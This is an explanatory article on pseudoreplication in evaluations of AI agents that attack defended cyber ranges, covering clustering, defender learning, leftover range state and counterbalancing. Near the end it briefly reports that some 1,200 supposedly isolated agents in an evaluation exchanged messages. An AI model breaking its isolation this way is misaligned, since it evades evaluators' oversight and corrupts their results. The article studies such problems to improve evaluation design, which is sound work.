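# Pseudoreplication in AI cyber evaluations: repeated attack runs against the same defenders or range

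## What an independent trial is, and why repeated attack runs may not be one

Evaluators usually measure how well an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act on computers) can attack a computer network by letting it try many times and counting how often it gets in. Such tests are prone to pseudoreplication, the statistical mistake of treating repeated observations as independent trials of the thing the claim is about. A hundred attacks on the same few defenders give much less information about defenders in general than a hundred attacks on a hundred different ones, so a margin of error calculated from 100 independent trials will be too small.

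Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often its agent can break into an actively defended network. It finds five defender teams, each consisting of people or AI agents who try to detect and stop the attack, along with their tools and procedures. The laboratory launches 20 runs against each team, where a run is one attempted attack from start to finish with a recorded outcome.

| Defender team | Runs | Intrusions | Success rate |
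|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| B | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| C | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| D | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| E | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The obvious summary is a success rate of 40%, and introductory textbooks supply a formula for its uncertainty, the standard error of a proportion:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the laboratory repeated the whole evaluation many times. Roughly two-thirds of the repeats would land within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% within 1.96 standard errors. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the 40% estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. The 95% is a property of the method. Across many evaluations, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true rate, provided the standard error was right each time.

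Whether the 30% to 50% interval is right depends on whether the variance should be divided by 100. If a run scores 1 for an intrusion and 0 for a failure, the variance of a single run is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. When runs are independent, averaging 100 of them divides this variance by 100, because good luck in some runs cancels bad luck in others. If runs tend to succeed or fail together, less of the luck cancels, and 100 is too large a number to divide by. An interval that treats every run as an independent trial, as this one does, is called a naive interval.

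### What a defended evaluation consists of

The attacking agent consists of a model, the software that passes the model's commands to a terminal, and a budget of time and computation. It works on a range, a network of machines built for the purpose, where an attacker can't harm anyone outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into chains of attack steps. Detection tools monitor the machines and raise alerts, which the defender team reads and responds to.

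The last element is the outcome measure, the rule for what counts as success, which evaluators can define in many ways. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran 23 contests in which AI teams attacked and defended against each other. It recorded whether an attacker gained initial access, whether it captured the files that prove user or administrator control, and whether the defender found and patched the weakness. The invented laboratory records only whether each run ended in an intrusion.

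Many evaluations omit the defender team. AISI wrote in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. Its later and much harder range, Zero Energy, did run automated endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks malicious activity), but it had no security team and no human or AI incident response, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on static ranges but only 0–55% once AI defender agents joined in.

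Defenders are missing largely because they are expensive, and evaluations that do include them have few for the same reason. Attack runs are cheap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the model then solved it in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Another run would cost about the same, while a second range of the same quality might take months to build.

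Live human defenders are scarcer still. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reported that NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, a defence exercise on a cyber range, occupied some 1,800 soldiers and civilians for seven days. Ireland took part with more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks and fielded two teams. One team lost control of its simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, while the other kept control throughout. An evaluator who wanted 20 such teams for a week each would have to organise something on the scale of the whole exercise.

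AI defenders are cheaper than human ones, and a laboratory can start as many copies as it likes. But a hundred copies of one defender agent, with the same instructions and tools on the same network, do not support a claim about defenders in general as a hundred different teams would. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) drew on 134 episodes of attack and defence, around 30 for each type of defender agent, all in one scenario. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, every defender experiment used an identical system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Both are sensible ways to spend a limited budget, but they produce far more runs than different defenders and scenarios.

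### Independence and clusters

Trials are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another to someone who already knows the overall success rate. The runs in the invented data fail this test. Overall, 40% of runs succeeded. But when one of the 40 successful runs is picked at random, another run against the same team succeeded 56% of the time. For the 60 failed runs, the figure is only 29%. The outcome of one run helps predict the other because it is a clue to which team the agent was facing.

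The table supports the same conclusion. If all 100 runs had been independent trials with a 40% chance of success, each team would have had about 8 intrusions on average, and a team's count would have fallen between 4 and 12 about 96% of the time. Team A had 16 and team E had 1. A chi-square test measures how far a set of counts strays from what a single common rate would produce. By that test, independent runs with a common success rate would produce counts at least this uneven about 4 times in a million.

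Runs can be dependent even when none of them influences another. Suppose five bent coins, each with its own bias, are drawn from a bag and tossed 20 times each. No toss affects the next, so the 20 tosses of the first coin are independent trials of that coin's bias. But the 100 tosses are not independent trials of the average bias of all the coins in the bag, because they come from only five coins. Independence therefore depends on the claim as well as on the runs. The same 20 intrusion attempts against team A can be independent trials of how often the agent beats team A, but dependent trials of how often it beats a corporate security team.

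A cluster is a group of runs that share something that affects the outcome. In the example, each defender team's 20 runs form a cluster. Runs on the same range also form one. If all five teams guarded copies of the same network, all 100 runs would belong to a single range cluster, and the results could not show how the agent would do on a different network. The network can matter a great deal. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested the same defender, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, on two networks. On a military network, it contained the attack completely, with none of the 15 hosts lost. On an enterprise network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%, but fell far short of containing the attack. This is only an illustration, because there was one range of each type and the two scenarios differed in many ways.

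Zero Energy shows how little repetition can add within one cluster. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. After the first few successes, evaluators could learn little more from another one about whether GPT-6.2 Astra can beat Zero Energy, and almost nothing about whether it can beat a different hardened network. The runs also shared a flaw. Help Net Security notes that a misconfigured router let the attacker disguise its connections as coming from inside the range, a better starting position than AISI had intended. Averaging the twelve runs does not remove the effect of that mistake.

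### Hurlbert's pseudoreplication

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Stuart Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) defined it as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect when either the treatment has no replicates (though there may be many samples) or the replicates are not statistically independent. Inferential statistics are methods, such as significance tests, for drawing wider conclusions from a sample. In one of his examples, an ecologist tests whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre in a lake than at 10 metres by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it is no evidence that depth affects rotting, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

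Hurlbert located the fault in combining a design with an analysis that does not suit it. Taking many samples from one pond is fine, and often wise, because it measures that pond more precisely, but it does not add ponds. Likewise, the 20 runs against team A are useful if the laboratory wants to know team A's own rate, but running more of them would not add a sixth team.

Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies from 156 papers and found pseudoreplication in 48 of them, which is 27% of all the studies and 48% of the 101 that used inferential statistics. He described the papers as representative though not random. A wider survey by his graduate students, which included laboratory work, found pseudoreplication in 26% of the clearly described studies that used such statistics. The pattern across subjects matters more for cyber evaluations than the exact percentage, because researchers cut corners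 on replication where it is expensive, and defender teams are very expensive. Pseudoreplication affected half of the studies of small mammals, where field experiments are hardest to run, and about 10% of those on freshwater plankton, where they are easiest.

The statistical ideas behind pseudoreplication were old. In *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, Hurlbert (1993) recalled that a referee found nothing in his manuscript on pseudoreplication that was new to ecology or applied statistics, and thought it would be better as a letter to a bulletin. The term and his count of errors caught on anyway, though later writers have disputed how broadly the idea should apply. Hurlbert sorted the errors he found into three main kinds.

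Simple pseudoreplication means taking many samples from only one experimental unit per treatment. Hurlbert gives the example of testing a herbicide that has no effect on the beetles in a field. Suppose the field is split in two, one half happens to hold 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50, and only one half is sprayed. With 30 samples from each half, a standard test wrongly finds an effect 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and the error rate approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. If the spray is instead assigned at random to many small separate plots, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. The equivalent in attack runs is a laboratory that gives a new detection tool to one defender team but not another, attacks each team 500 times and attributes any difference to the tool.

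Temporal pseudoreplication is the same error made over time. The experimenter measures one unit on successive dates and counts each date as a replicate. A laboratory would make this error by attacking one defender team every Monday for ten weeks and reporting the result as if it had attacked ten teams.

In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the experimenter has real replicates but pools their data, discarding the variation between them. In Hurlbert's hypothetical example, an experimenter tests whether foxes alter the sex ratio of voles, using two plots open to foxes and two fenced plots. Males make up 63% and 56% of the catch on the open plots, and 60% and 43% on the fenced ones. Pooling the animals gives 61% against 44%, a gap that is significant at the usual 5% level. Nearly all of that gap comes from one fenced plot, which was unlike the other three and supplied most of the animals. The variation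 between plots was the only basis for judging whether a gap of that size is meaningful.

The naive interval for the five defender teams is sacrificial pseudoreplication in this sense if the laboratory presents it as an answer about defender teams in general. The laboratory had five separate results, ranging from 5% to 80%, and pooled them into a single 40 out of 100 before calculating the interval. An interval calculated from the five team rates runs from about 2% to 78%, compared with 30% to 50% for the naive one.

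## Deciding which defenders and networks the claim is about

The laboratory needs the wide interval for a claim about defender teams in general, but the narrow one is enough if it only wants to say how often its agent beats these five teams. It can't settle this by looking at the data, so it has to decide what the claim is about before it calculates anything.

The unit that counts as an independent trial changes with the claim:

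| Claim | Independent unit | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent beats team A on its range in its present state | The run | 20 |
| The agent beats teams like these | The team | 5 |
| The agent beats defended networks of this type | The range together with its team | 5 if each team had its own network, 1 if all five guarded copies of the same one |
| The agent does better than a rival agent against team A | The run, for team A only | 20 per agent, if the rival also makes 20 runs |

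For the claim about team A, the agent's 20 runs are ordinary independent trials, 16 of which ended in intrusion. Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, puts the success rate between 58% and 92%. With 200 runs at the same success rate, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%. The claim is limited to the team "in its present state" because a team that learns from the first ten attacks is a different opponent by the twentieth.

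More runs against the same five teams would barely reduce the uncertainty in the claim about teams like these. If the laboratory attacked each team an unlimited number of times and the rates stayed as far apart as they seem to be, the interval would shrink only from 2–78% to about 4–76%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having tested only five teams.

For the claim about defended networks, the independent unit is a team together with its network. If each team guards its own network, the laboratory can't tell whether team E held out because of its people or its network, but it doesn't need to, because the claim covers both together.

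Repeated runs against team A are enough to compare the agent with a rival agent, provided that the conclusion is limited to team A. The result might not hold for team B, because the rival might be better at exploiting a weakness that team A has and team B doesn't.

Ecologists face the same choice. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996) point out in *Pseudoreplication Revisited* that what counts as a replicate may depend on the hypothesis and on how widely the experimenter wants to generalise. Some evaluators of language models now make this choice explicitly. In *GYROval*, a test of the cultural values that models express, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) used the scenario rather than the single response as their unit of analysis.

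### Fixed and sampled defenders

A defender team is fixed if the claim is about that team, and sampled if it stands in for a larger group, called the population. A bank that tests an agent against its own five security teams has fixed defenders. Run-to-run luck is then the only source of error, and the standard error of the 40% success rate is 4.2 percentage points. The naive formula gives a slightly higher 4.9 because it counts differences between teams as luck, even though each team faced exactly 20 attacks by design. If the five teams are instead a random draw from a very large population, the standard error is 13.5 points, because another draw would have included different teams.

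Evaluators rarely draw defenders at random. They use contractors they already work with, students who volunteer or teams that happen to be at an exercise. An interval calculated from such a convenience sample describes the population of teams that this way of recruiting would tend to produce, which may not be the population the evaluator has in mind.

Suppose half of all corporate teams are strong and lose to the agent 20% of the time, while the other half are weak and lose 70% of the time. The true average is 45%. If strong teams are three times as likely to volunteer, the average among volunteers is about 33%. Recruiting more volunteers narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered near 33%, not 45%. The only remedies are to recruit differently or to describe the teams so that readers can judge how closely those teams resemble the defenders they care about.

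Psychologists call the same error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a name Herbert Clark gave it in 1973. Suppose an experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs, times how fast 50 people recognise each word, and concludes that people recognise nouns faster than verbs. If the statistical test allows for variation between people but not between words, it supports a conclusion only about other people reading the same 40 words. Other nouns and verbs might give a different result because they differ in length or in how common they are.

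Clark wanted researchers to treat both people and words as samples. The usual test statistic, F, measures a difference against the variation among whatever the test treats as sampled. Clark combined the F calculated across people (F₁) with the F calculated across words (F₂) into a conservative figure:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 4, min F′ is only 3. An evaluator who accounts for random variation between runs, but treats five defender teams as if no others existed, makes the mistake Clark described for words.

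### Why sampling and assignment decide

The usual correction for clustering is a clustered standard error, which statisticians compute from the variation between whole clusters, such as all the runs against one team, rather than between single runs. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster depends on how the researchers sampled their units and how they assigned treatments to them. On their account, correlation within clusters is neither necessary nor sufficient, so checking whether runs against the same team have correlated outcomes does not settle whether to cluster.

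Whether to cluster depends partly on how the sample was drawn. Suppose a laboratory draws 100 company networks at random from a register of 10,000 and attacks each one once. It then notices that most banks held out and most hospitals didn't, so outcomes correlate within industries. It still has no reason to cluster by industry, because each network entered the sample by its own random draw, and the naive interval is right for the average network on the register. A clustered standard error would be too large, perhaps by a wide margin. The laboratory in the earlier invented example instead picked five teams and collected 20 runs from each. It observed no other teams, so a claim about teams in general requires clustering by team.

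The runs themselves can't reveal which of these situations applies. As Abadie and colleagues point out, a sample shows how much its clusters differ but not what share of all the clusters it contains. That has to come from outside knowledge. In their formula, the true variance is a weighted average:

variance = q × (variance if the study covers every cluster) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance)

Here q is the share of the population's clusters that the study covers. They derive the weighting for the average effect of a treatment, but it also holds for a plain success rate when the laboratory picks its teams at random. If a company has exactly ten defender teams and the laboratory tested five, q is 0.5 and the standard error of the 40% success rate is 10.0 points. The same 100 outcomes therefore have a standard error of 4.2, 10.0 or 13.5 points, depending on whether the claim covers the five tested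 teams, all ten or a great many.

Assignment matters when the laboratory is measuring the effect of a change, such as a new detection tool. If it gives the tool to some teams and not to others, it has assigned the treatment to whole clusters, so it must cluster its standard errors by team even if it drew the runs at random. If it switches the tool on and off at random between runs against the same team, much of the difference between teams cancels out, and conventional clustered standard errors can be far too large.

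Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of college attendance on earnings using US census data on 2.6 million people in 52 clusters (the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia). With attendance measured person by person, the conventional clustered standard error was about 23 times the one that treated people as independent. Their own estimator, which accounts for the fact that the study covered every state, gave a standard error only about three times that baseline.

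An evaluator with five teams should use this paper's rule but not its new formulas. The formulas assume many sampled clusters, and the improved estimators help little when the study covers only a small share of the clusters in the population. Most tests of defender teams cover only a small share, and in that case the authors accept the conventional clustered error.

The rule would also be easy to abuse. A laboratory could declare its five teams to be the whole population, publish the narrow interval, and then write about "defended networks" in general. In a 2017 working paper, Abadie and colleagues ask researchers to state whether the population of interest contains clusters that are not in the sample, and for cyber evaluations it nearly always does.

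### The dispute over the term

Some scientists think that reviewers allege pseudoreplication too often, or that the concept is confused. Their argument matters most to an evaluator who can test only one defender team.

In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, Oksanen (2001) wrote as an ecologist who studies predators, grazers and plants over areas so large that a second copy of the experiment may be too expensive. Researchers who insist on replicates often shrink the experiment until it no longer tests the theory. The cyber equivalent would be a laboratory that replaces one realistic network and its professional team with 20 toy networks and scripted defenders.

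He also had an argument from logic. A scientific prediction, he held, is a statement about all systems of some kind, and what applies to all must apply to any. A single system can therefore test it, as long as the predicted change is much bigger than the ordinary variation between systems. He would still calculate the statistics, as a courtesy to the reader, and he set out what they contribute:

p₀ = pₛ + pₗ − pₛpₗ

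Here pₛ is the probability that sampling error and random variation within the site would produce the observed difference, and pₗ is the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would produce it. Together they give p₀, the probability of seeing the difference if the treatment does nothing. Statistical methods can estimate pₛ, but estimating pₗ requires knowledge of the system.

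Hurlbert replied in 2004, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, that Oksanen had misunderstood the charge of pseudoreplication, which was against a kind of analysis and not against unreplicated experiments themselves. He also corrected his own abstract, which had implied that an experiment without replicated treatments never permits a valid test. Such an experiment can permit one if, for instance, the experimenter applies a different dose to each unit and fits a line through the results.

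But he thought a single pair of units was a poor test of theory. As in his beetle example, enough measurements will almost always produce a significant difference even if the treatment does nothing, and half the time that difference will be in the predicted direction.

In his reply, *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen conceded that the label is fair when authors present such a contrast as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect. He proposed a neutral name, "experimental event", for an imperfect design that is honestly described. He did not accept the figure of one half, because his predictions concern the size of a change as well as its direction. If a theory predicts that voles will strip an island of its woody plants, a slight difference in the right direction doesn't confirm it.

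Schank and Koehnle made a broader attack on the concept in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009). In a conference abstract, *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, Schank divides the concept into the worry that samples close together in space or time are not independent and the worry that the sampling doesn't match the scope of the hypothesis. He argues that both rest on misunderstandings of statistical inference. Hurlbert (2010) responded with a list of twelve errors of fact or attribution in Schank and Koehnle's work.

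The second worry seems hard to dismiss for cyber evaluations, whatever the merits of that exchange. Someone who has tested five teams and writes about all teams has to assume something about the untested ones, regardless of their view of hypothesis testing.

The critics have a stronger case when they say the label is misused. Heffner and colleagues reviewed 119 field experiments and first judged 29% to be pseudoreplicated, but cut the figure to 12% after writing to the experimenters and considering their replies. Many of the false alarms came from papers that described their design or tests too vaguely. Evaluators would avoid most of these by stating clearly how many teams, networks and runs they had, and which runs went with which team.

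Oksanen and Hurlbert disagree less than their tone suggests about what to do with one defender team. Both would let the laboratory run the exercise but not claim statistical proof about defenders in general. Oksanen would advise choosing a claim that one team can test. For example, one team that keeps the agent out for a week refutes the claim that no defender team can do so, and one intrusion establishes that the agent can break into a network with live defenders. But most evaluations are meant to estimate a rate, and one team can neither refute nor establish that an agent beats 40% of teams. Hurlbert would advise reporting the rate against the team tested, with an interval that applies only to that team.

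Oksanen and Hurlbert disagree about what a laboratory can conclude when it changes something. Suppose the agent breaks in 16 times out of 20, the team installs a new detection tool, and the agent then breaks in 4 times out of 20. A standard test puts pₛ at about 0.0004. If people who know the team think there is a one in five chance that practice alone would have improved it this much, then pₗ is 0.20 and p₀ is also about 0.20. A thousand more runs against the same team would not lower p₀. Oksanen would let the laboratory credit the tool if informed readers agreed that pₗ was close to zero, whereas Hurlbert would want more teams before calling the result evidence about the tool.

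Hurlbert's argument is stronger for cyber evaluations, at least for now. Oksanen's method requires a predicted change much larger than the ordinary variation between systems, and an evaluator with one team can't measure how much teams vary. The little evidence available suggests that defences vary a lot between settings. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, for example, an AI defender contained the attack completely on one network but not on the other.

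Oksanen and Hurlbert also disagree about which experiments to fund. Oksanen would fund many unreplicated experiments in different places and combine the results by meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. Hurlbert doubts that pooling can make up for the noise in individual studies, and would rather fund fewer experiments with modest replication. For cyber evaluations, the choice is between five laboratories that each test one team and one laboratory that tests five. Five laboratories would probably find more varied teams, but their results would combine well only if they used the same agent, time limit and definition of an intrusion.

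### Counting the nouns

An evaluator can mostly settle which defenders and networks a claim is about by writing the claim as a sentence and underlining each noun that names something the study could have swapped for another of the same kind, such as a defender or a network. The evaluator then counts how many of each the study had.

Suppose the five teams in the example all guarded copies of one network, and the laboratory wants to write, "This agent breaks into defended corporate networks 40% of the time." In that sentence, "defended" implies a defender team and "of the time" implies runs, though neither is named.

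| Noun | Could it have been another one? | How many the laboratory had |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | No, the claim is about this one | 1 |
| Defender team | Yes | 5 |
| Corporate network | Yes | 1 |
| Run | Yes | 100 |

The problem is in the row for networks. The sentence is about corporate networks in general, but the laboratory had only one network, so it has no basis for putting any interval around that claim.

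When the defenders are AI agents, the nouns that a claim implies but doesn't state are the easiest to miss. A claim about "AI defenders" also covers their model, instructions and tools, and each needs its own row.

If the evaluation included only one example of something the claim generalizes about, such as a network, the laboratory can either find more examples or limit the claim to that one. Finding another network may take months, while rewriting the claim takes a minute: "When teams like these five defend this network, the agent breaks in 40% of the time (95% confidence interval 2% to 78%)." To report the narrower interval, the laboratory also has to limit the claim to the five teams it tested: "Against these five teams, on this network, the agent breaks in 40% of the time (32% to 48%)."

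## What makes runs against the same defenders alike, and how to limit it

Even a claim about five named teams on one network assumes that the 20 runs against each team are independent. The way a laboratory conducts the test can make them dependent. For example, a password stolen in one run may still work in the next, and analysts who caught the agent in the morning may recognise it in the afternoon. Statisticians measure the resulting similarity between runs with the intraclass correlation (ρ), but evaluators cannot tell the cause from ρ alone, and what they can do about the similarity depends on its cause.

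Runs against the same defenders are alike partly because of the defenders themselves. The agent usually fails against team E because team E is good, and no procedure should hide that. The rest of the similarity comes from how the laboratory builds its range and schedules its runs. Removing this second part makes the 20 runs against team E better evidence about team E.

### Features that every run meets

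Every run on a single range faces the same network layout, accounts, passwords, and detection rules. Suppose that 14 of the agent's 16 successful intrusions against team A used one administrator password that somebody had reused on a backup server. The 80% success rate would then mostly reflect that password, and it might fall sharply if the team changed it. Evaluators could find this in the logs, where those 14 runs would follow nearly the same path, but not from the success rate alone.

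Comparing runs cannot reveal a feature, such as a setup mistake, that is the same in all of them, however many there are, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports two such mistakes in its tests on ADS-24, a network of 37 virtual machines attacked by an automated tool called Lore. Monitoring software was meant to run on the machine where Lore started, but it was left out by mistake for the whole evaluation. The defenders therefore never saw what Lore did on that machine and could not expel it from the network. Because of the other mistake, the automated defenders never received one type of warning, about connections to other parts of the network.

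Building a second range is the thorough remedy, but it is expensive. Randomly varying the existing range from run to run costs less. Before each ADS-24 episode, the researchers randomly chose whether simulated employees would be at work sending emails and opening files, and whether to remove some of three minor machines. They also chose between two attack strategies. Under the "Guided" strategy, Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. Under the "Exploratory" strategy, it picked targets more randomly and had more actions available.

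The researchers scored each episode by a cost, which adds up the damage from machines that Lore took over and the disruption the defender caused by shutting down or isolating machines. Lower is better. These are the averages with the simulated employees at work:

| Defender | Cost against Guided | Cost against Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule that reacts to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
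| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with unreliable alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

With only the Guided strategy, the researchers would have found that doing nothing beat every automated defender. Against the Exploratory strategy, the agent trained with unreliable alerts did better than doing nothing, and the human operators did far better than either. The attack strategy was the most significant influence on every defender's score, so fixing it would have made the results of all 134 episodes depend on one arbitrary choice.

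Removing the three minor machines, by contrast, made no significant difference to any defender. None of them was on the list of machines the Guided strategy targeted. Random variation only helps if it changes something that affects the outcome, such as where the weak password is, which machine the attacker starts from or how many false alarms the defenders must sort through.

Random variation also covers only the variants that somebody programmed. Every ADS-24 episode used the same basic network, attack tool and starting machine. Random variation could not make up for the small number of human operators either. Five took part, three against Guided and two against Exploratory, with one score each. Repeated attempts by the same person therefore did not inflate the sample, but two or three people per strategy is very few.

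### State left by earlier runs

An attack changes the network. It can leave behind a stolen password, an open connection or a half-finished exploit that makes the next run easier. It can also make the next run harder if the defenders have blocked an address or shut down the machine the agent needs.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at RAND, a policy research organisation. During tests of AI models on hacking challenges, one model took advantage of the progress that an earlier, different model had made on a target, which saved it time and money. This can happen without any communication between the models, as long as they attack the same machine in turn.

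When two agents are compared, progress left over from the first makes the second look better than it is. In a series of runs by one agent, leftover progress makes neighbouring runs alike. The laboratory can check whether intrusions get quicker until somebody rebuilds the range, then slow down again. Another sign is that an agent's transcript may mention files or accounts that it did not create.

The remedy is to rebuild the range before every run. Each ADS-24 episode began from the same state, restored from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the whole network. The system then had half an hour to settle before the two-hour episode, so at least a fifth of the range's time was spent waiting. Resetting only after every tenth run would save hours but turn each batch of ten into a separate cluster.

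Restoring a snapshot resets only what the snapshot contains. It may miss notes the agent keeps on a separate server, or tickets and custom alert rules the defenders keep in their own system. Snapshots can also fall out of date. When a technical mishap wiped all of ADS-24, the researchers had to put back by hand some additions that the saved copy lacked. Even a perfect reset brings back the same network with the same weaknesses, and it doesn't erase what the human defenders remember.

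### Defenders who learn, tire or retune their alerts

A defender team that has seen the agent's usual opening moves can write an alert rule for them. Runs that would otherwise have succeeded then fail, so the team's success rate against the agent depends on how many attacks it has already seen.

Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) measured such learning under controlled conditions in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*. They recruited 120 people online to defend a small simulated network, and each person played seven games of 25 moves against the same attacker. Some faced an attacker that headed straight for the most important server, and others faced one that wandered through the network. People lost fewer points to the direct attacker as they gained practice, but barely improved against the wandering one. Every game started from the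 same network state, so the improvement came from the players, and completely resetting the network did not remove it.

Most of these players were not professionals. Only 12 of the 120 had more than five years' experience in network operations and security as well as at least a master's degree in a related field. Novices may well improve faster than a working security team because they have more to learn.

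*Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017) studied Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in which 19 trained teams defended networks against human attackers. The attackers tried to take control of a simulated airport's fuel station and spill the fuel. One team took 3 minutes 39 seconds to stop the first spill and 6 minutes 44 seconds to stop the second. By the end of the next day's attacks it took 7 seconds, although the attackers had used different methods. These times come from a single team that got slower before it got faster, and Maennel cautions that she would need more data before drawing conclusions about learning.

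Defenders also respond to the outcome of the previous attack. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had 80 people each play 40 rounds of a game in which they chose one part of a network to protect. People were more likely to protect the same part again after a successful defence than after a failure. The attacker, a program that learned as it played, also changed. About 66% of its moves were random in the first ten rounds but only 8% in the last ten. Human players did better than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, worse in the next ten and better again after that. The gaps were small in the final stage, and a 40-round average would hide the changes altogether. Aref and colleagues treated the participant rather than the round as the unit of their experiment.

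Learning about one attacker may not help against another. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) studied people playing a simulation game about security investment. Players who had done well against a fixed series of attacks often could not transfer their strategies to random ones, and some then did worse than players who had started out behind them. Experienced professionals who played more often did achieve better results, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The analysis compared the number of games with each player's best score, and the best of many attempts tends to be higher even if nobody learns.

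If defenders learn from earlier runs, the order of attacks affects any comparison between agents. Suppose two equally capable agents, X and Y, each attack a team ten times, and the team learns enough to cut any agent's success rate from 60% in the first ten runs to 40% in the second ten. Whichever agent goes first looks 20 points better. If X goes first against every team, testing more teams makes the wrong result look more certain.

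Counterbalancing means letting each agent go first equally often. With five teams, the most even split is three to two, which in this example leaves a false gap of 4 points, 52% against 48%. Mixing the agents within each team works better. The laboratory divides the 20 runs into ten pairs, with one run by each agent in every pair, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. The ADS-24 researchers used a similar scheme, drawing defenders at random without replacement so that each was used once before any was repeated. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by contrast, each scenario ran first without a defender agent and then with one. An AI attacker that keeps no memory would not learn from the first condition, but a change in the range or the model between the two conditions would look like an effect of the defender.

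Counterbalancing removes the effect of order only if defenders learn about equally from both agents. Facing a noisy agent may prepare a team for a quiet one better than the reverse, and Prebot and colleagues' results suggest that some attackers are easier to learn from than others. The laboratory can avoid the problem by having each team face only one agent, but it then needs more teams because differences between teams no longer cancel out.

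Defenders tire, so the laboratory should spread runs over several sessions. If a team faces twenty attacks in one day, the results will partly reflect how tired its analysts were that afternoon or who was on shift. Four sessions of five runs give a fairer average. But longer gaps also give the team time to discuss the attacks and write new rules between sessions, so the laboratory must balance reducing fatigue against limiting what the team learns. It can at least conceal which agent is attacking and ask the team to log every change to its alerts.

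A better option with AI defenders is to wipe their memory between runs. The automated defenders in ADS-24 kept no memory and always took the same action when given the same information, so they could not learn or tire.

How much of the defenders' learning the laboratory should remove depends on the claim. For a claim about an agent that attacks a company once, the first run against each fresh team is the most relevant, and the example contains only five such runs. For a claim about a persistent attacker who returns every week, the laboratory should let the teams learn and treat the whole series of attacks on one team as a single trial.

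### Runs that overlap or share information

Laboratories can start 20 agents at once to save time. If all 20 attack the same team, its analysts can investigate only a few of the alerts at a time, and one agent may get in because another has distracted them. The outcomes then depend on how many runs were under way. When the analysts are overloaded, most runs may succeed. At other times, one agent may succeed because the analysts were busy catching another, so the two runs have opposite outcomes.

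The ADS-24 results hint at this competition for attention. False alarms from the simulated employees raised the costs of all the automated defenders. Two of them also suffered more damage from the Guided attacker when the employees were present, and ADS-24 suggests that Lore may have gained time while the defender dealt with false alarms. ADS-24 reports that commands to shut down or isolate a machine sometimes failed because the monitoring system's event queue was full. Simultaneous runs that share one monitoring system could also fill its queue.

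The simplest precaution is to run one attack at a time against each team. If a real attacker would plausibly launch 20 agents together, the laboratory can test that, but the 20 agents then count as one attack with one outcome.

Runs may also share information directly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. It reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation exchanged messages in July 2026. When agents can do this, one agent's discovery may lead to hundreds of successes, so the number of successes is weak evidence of how often an agent working alone would succeed.

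Shared information would appear in the data as a burst of successes soon after the first one, often with the same unusual steps. Evaluators should test whether runs are isolated rather than assume it, and search the transcripts for material that a run could not have produced on its own. Runs that exchanged information belong in one cluster, even if they used separate machines.

### One model behind several attackers

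An evaluator may give one model several personalities to add variety. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) used five profiles modelled on known hacking groups, all run by Opus 4.6. Profiles like these may change which techniques the agent tries first, but they share the model's knowledge and blind spots. They also share the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, so a bug in how the scaffold reads a terminal affects all five.

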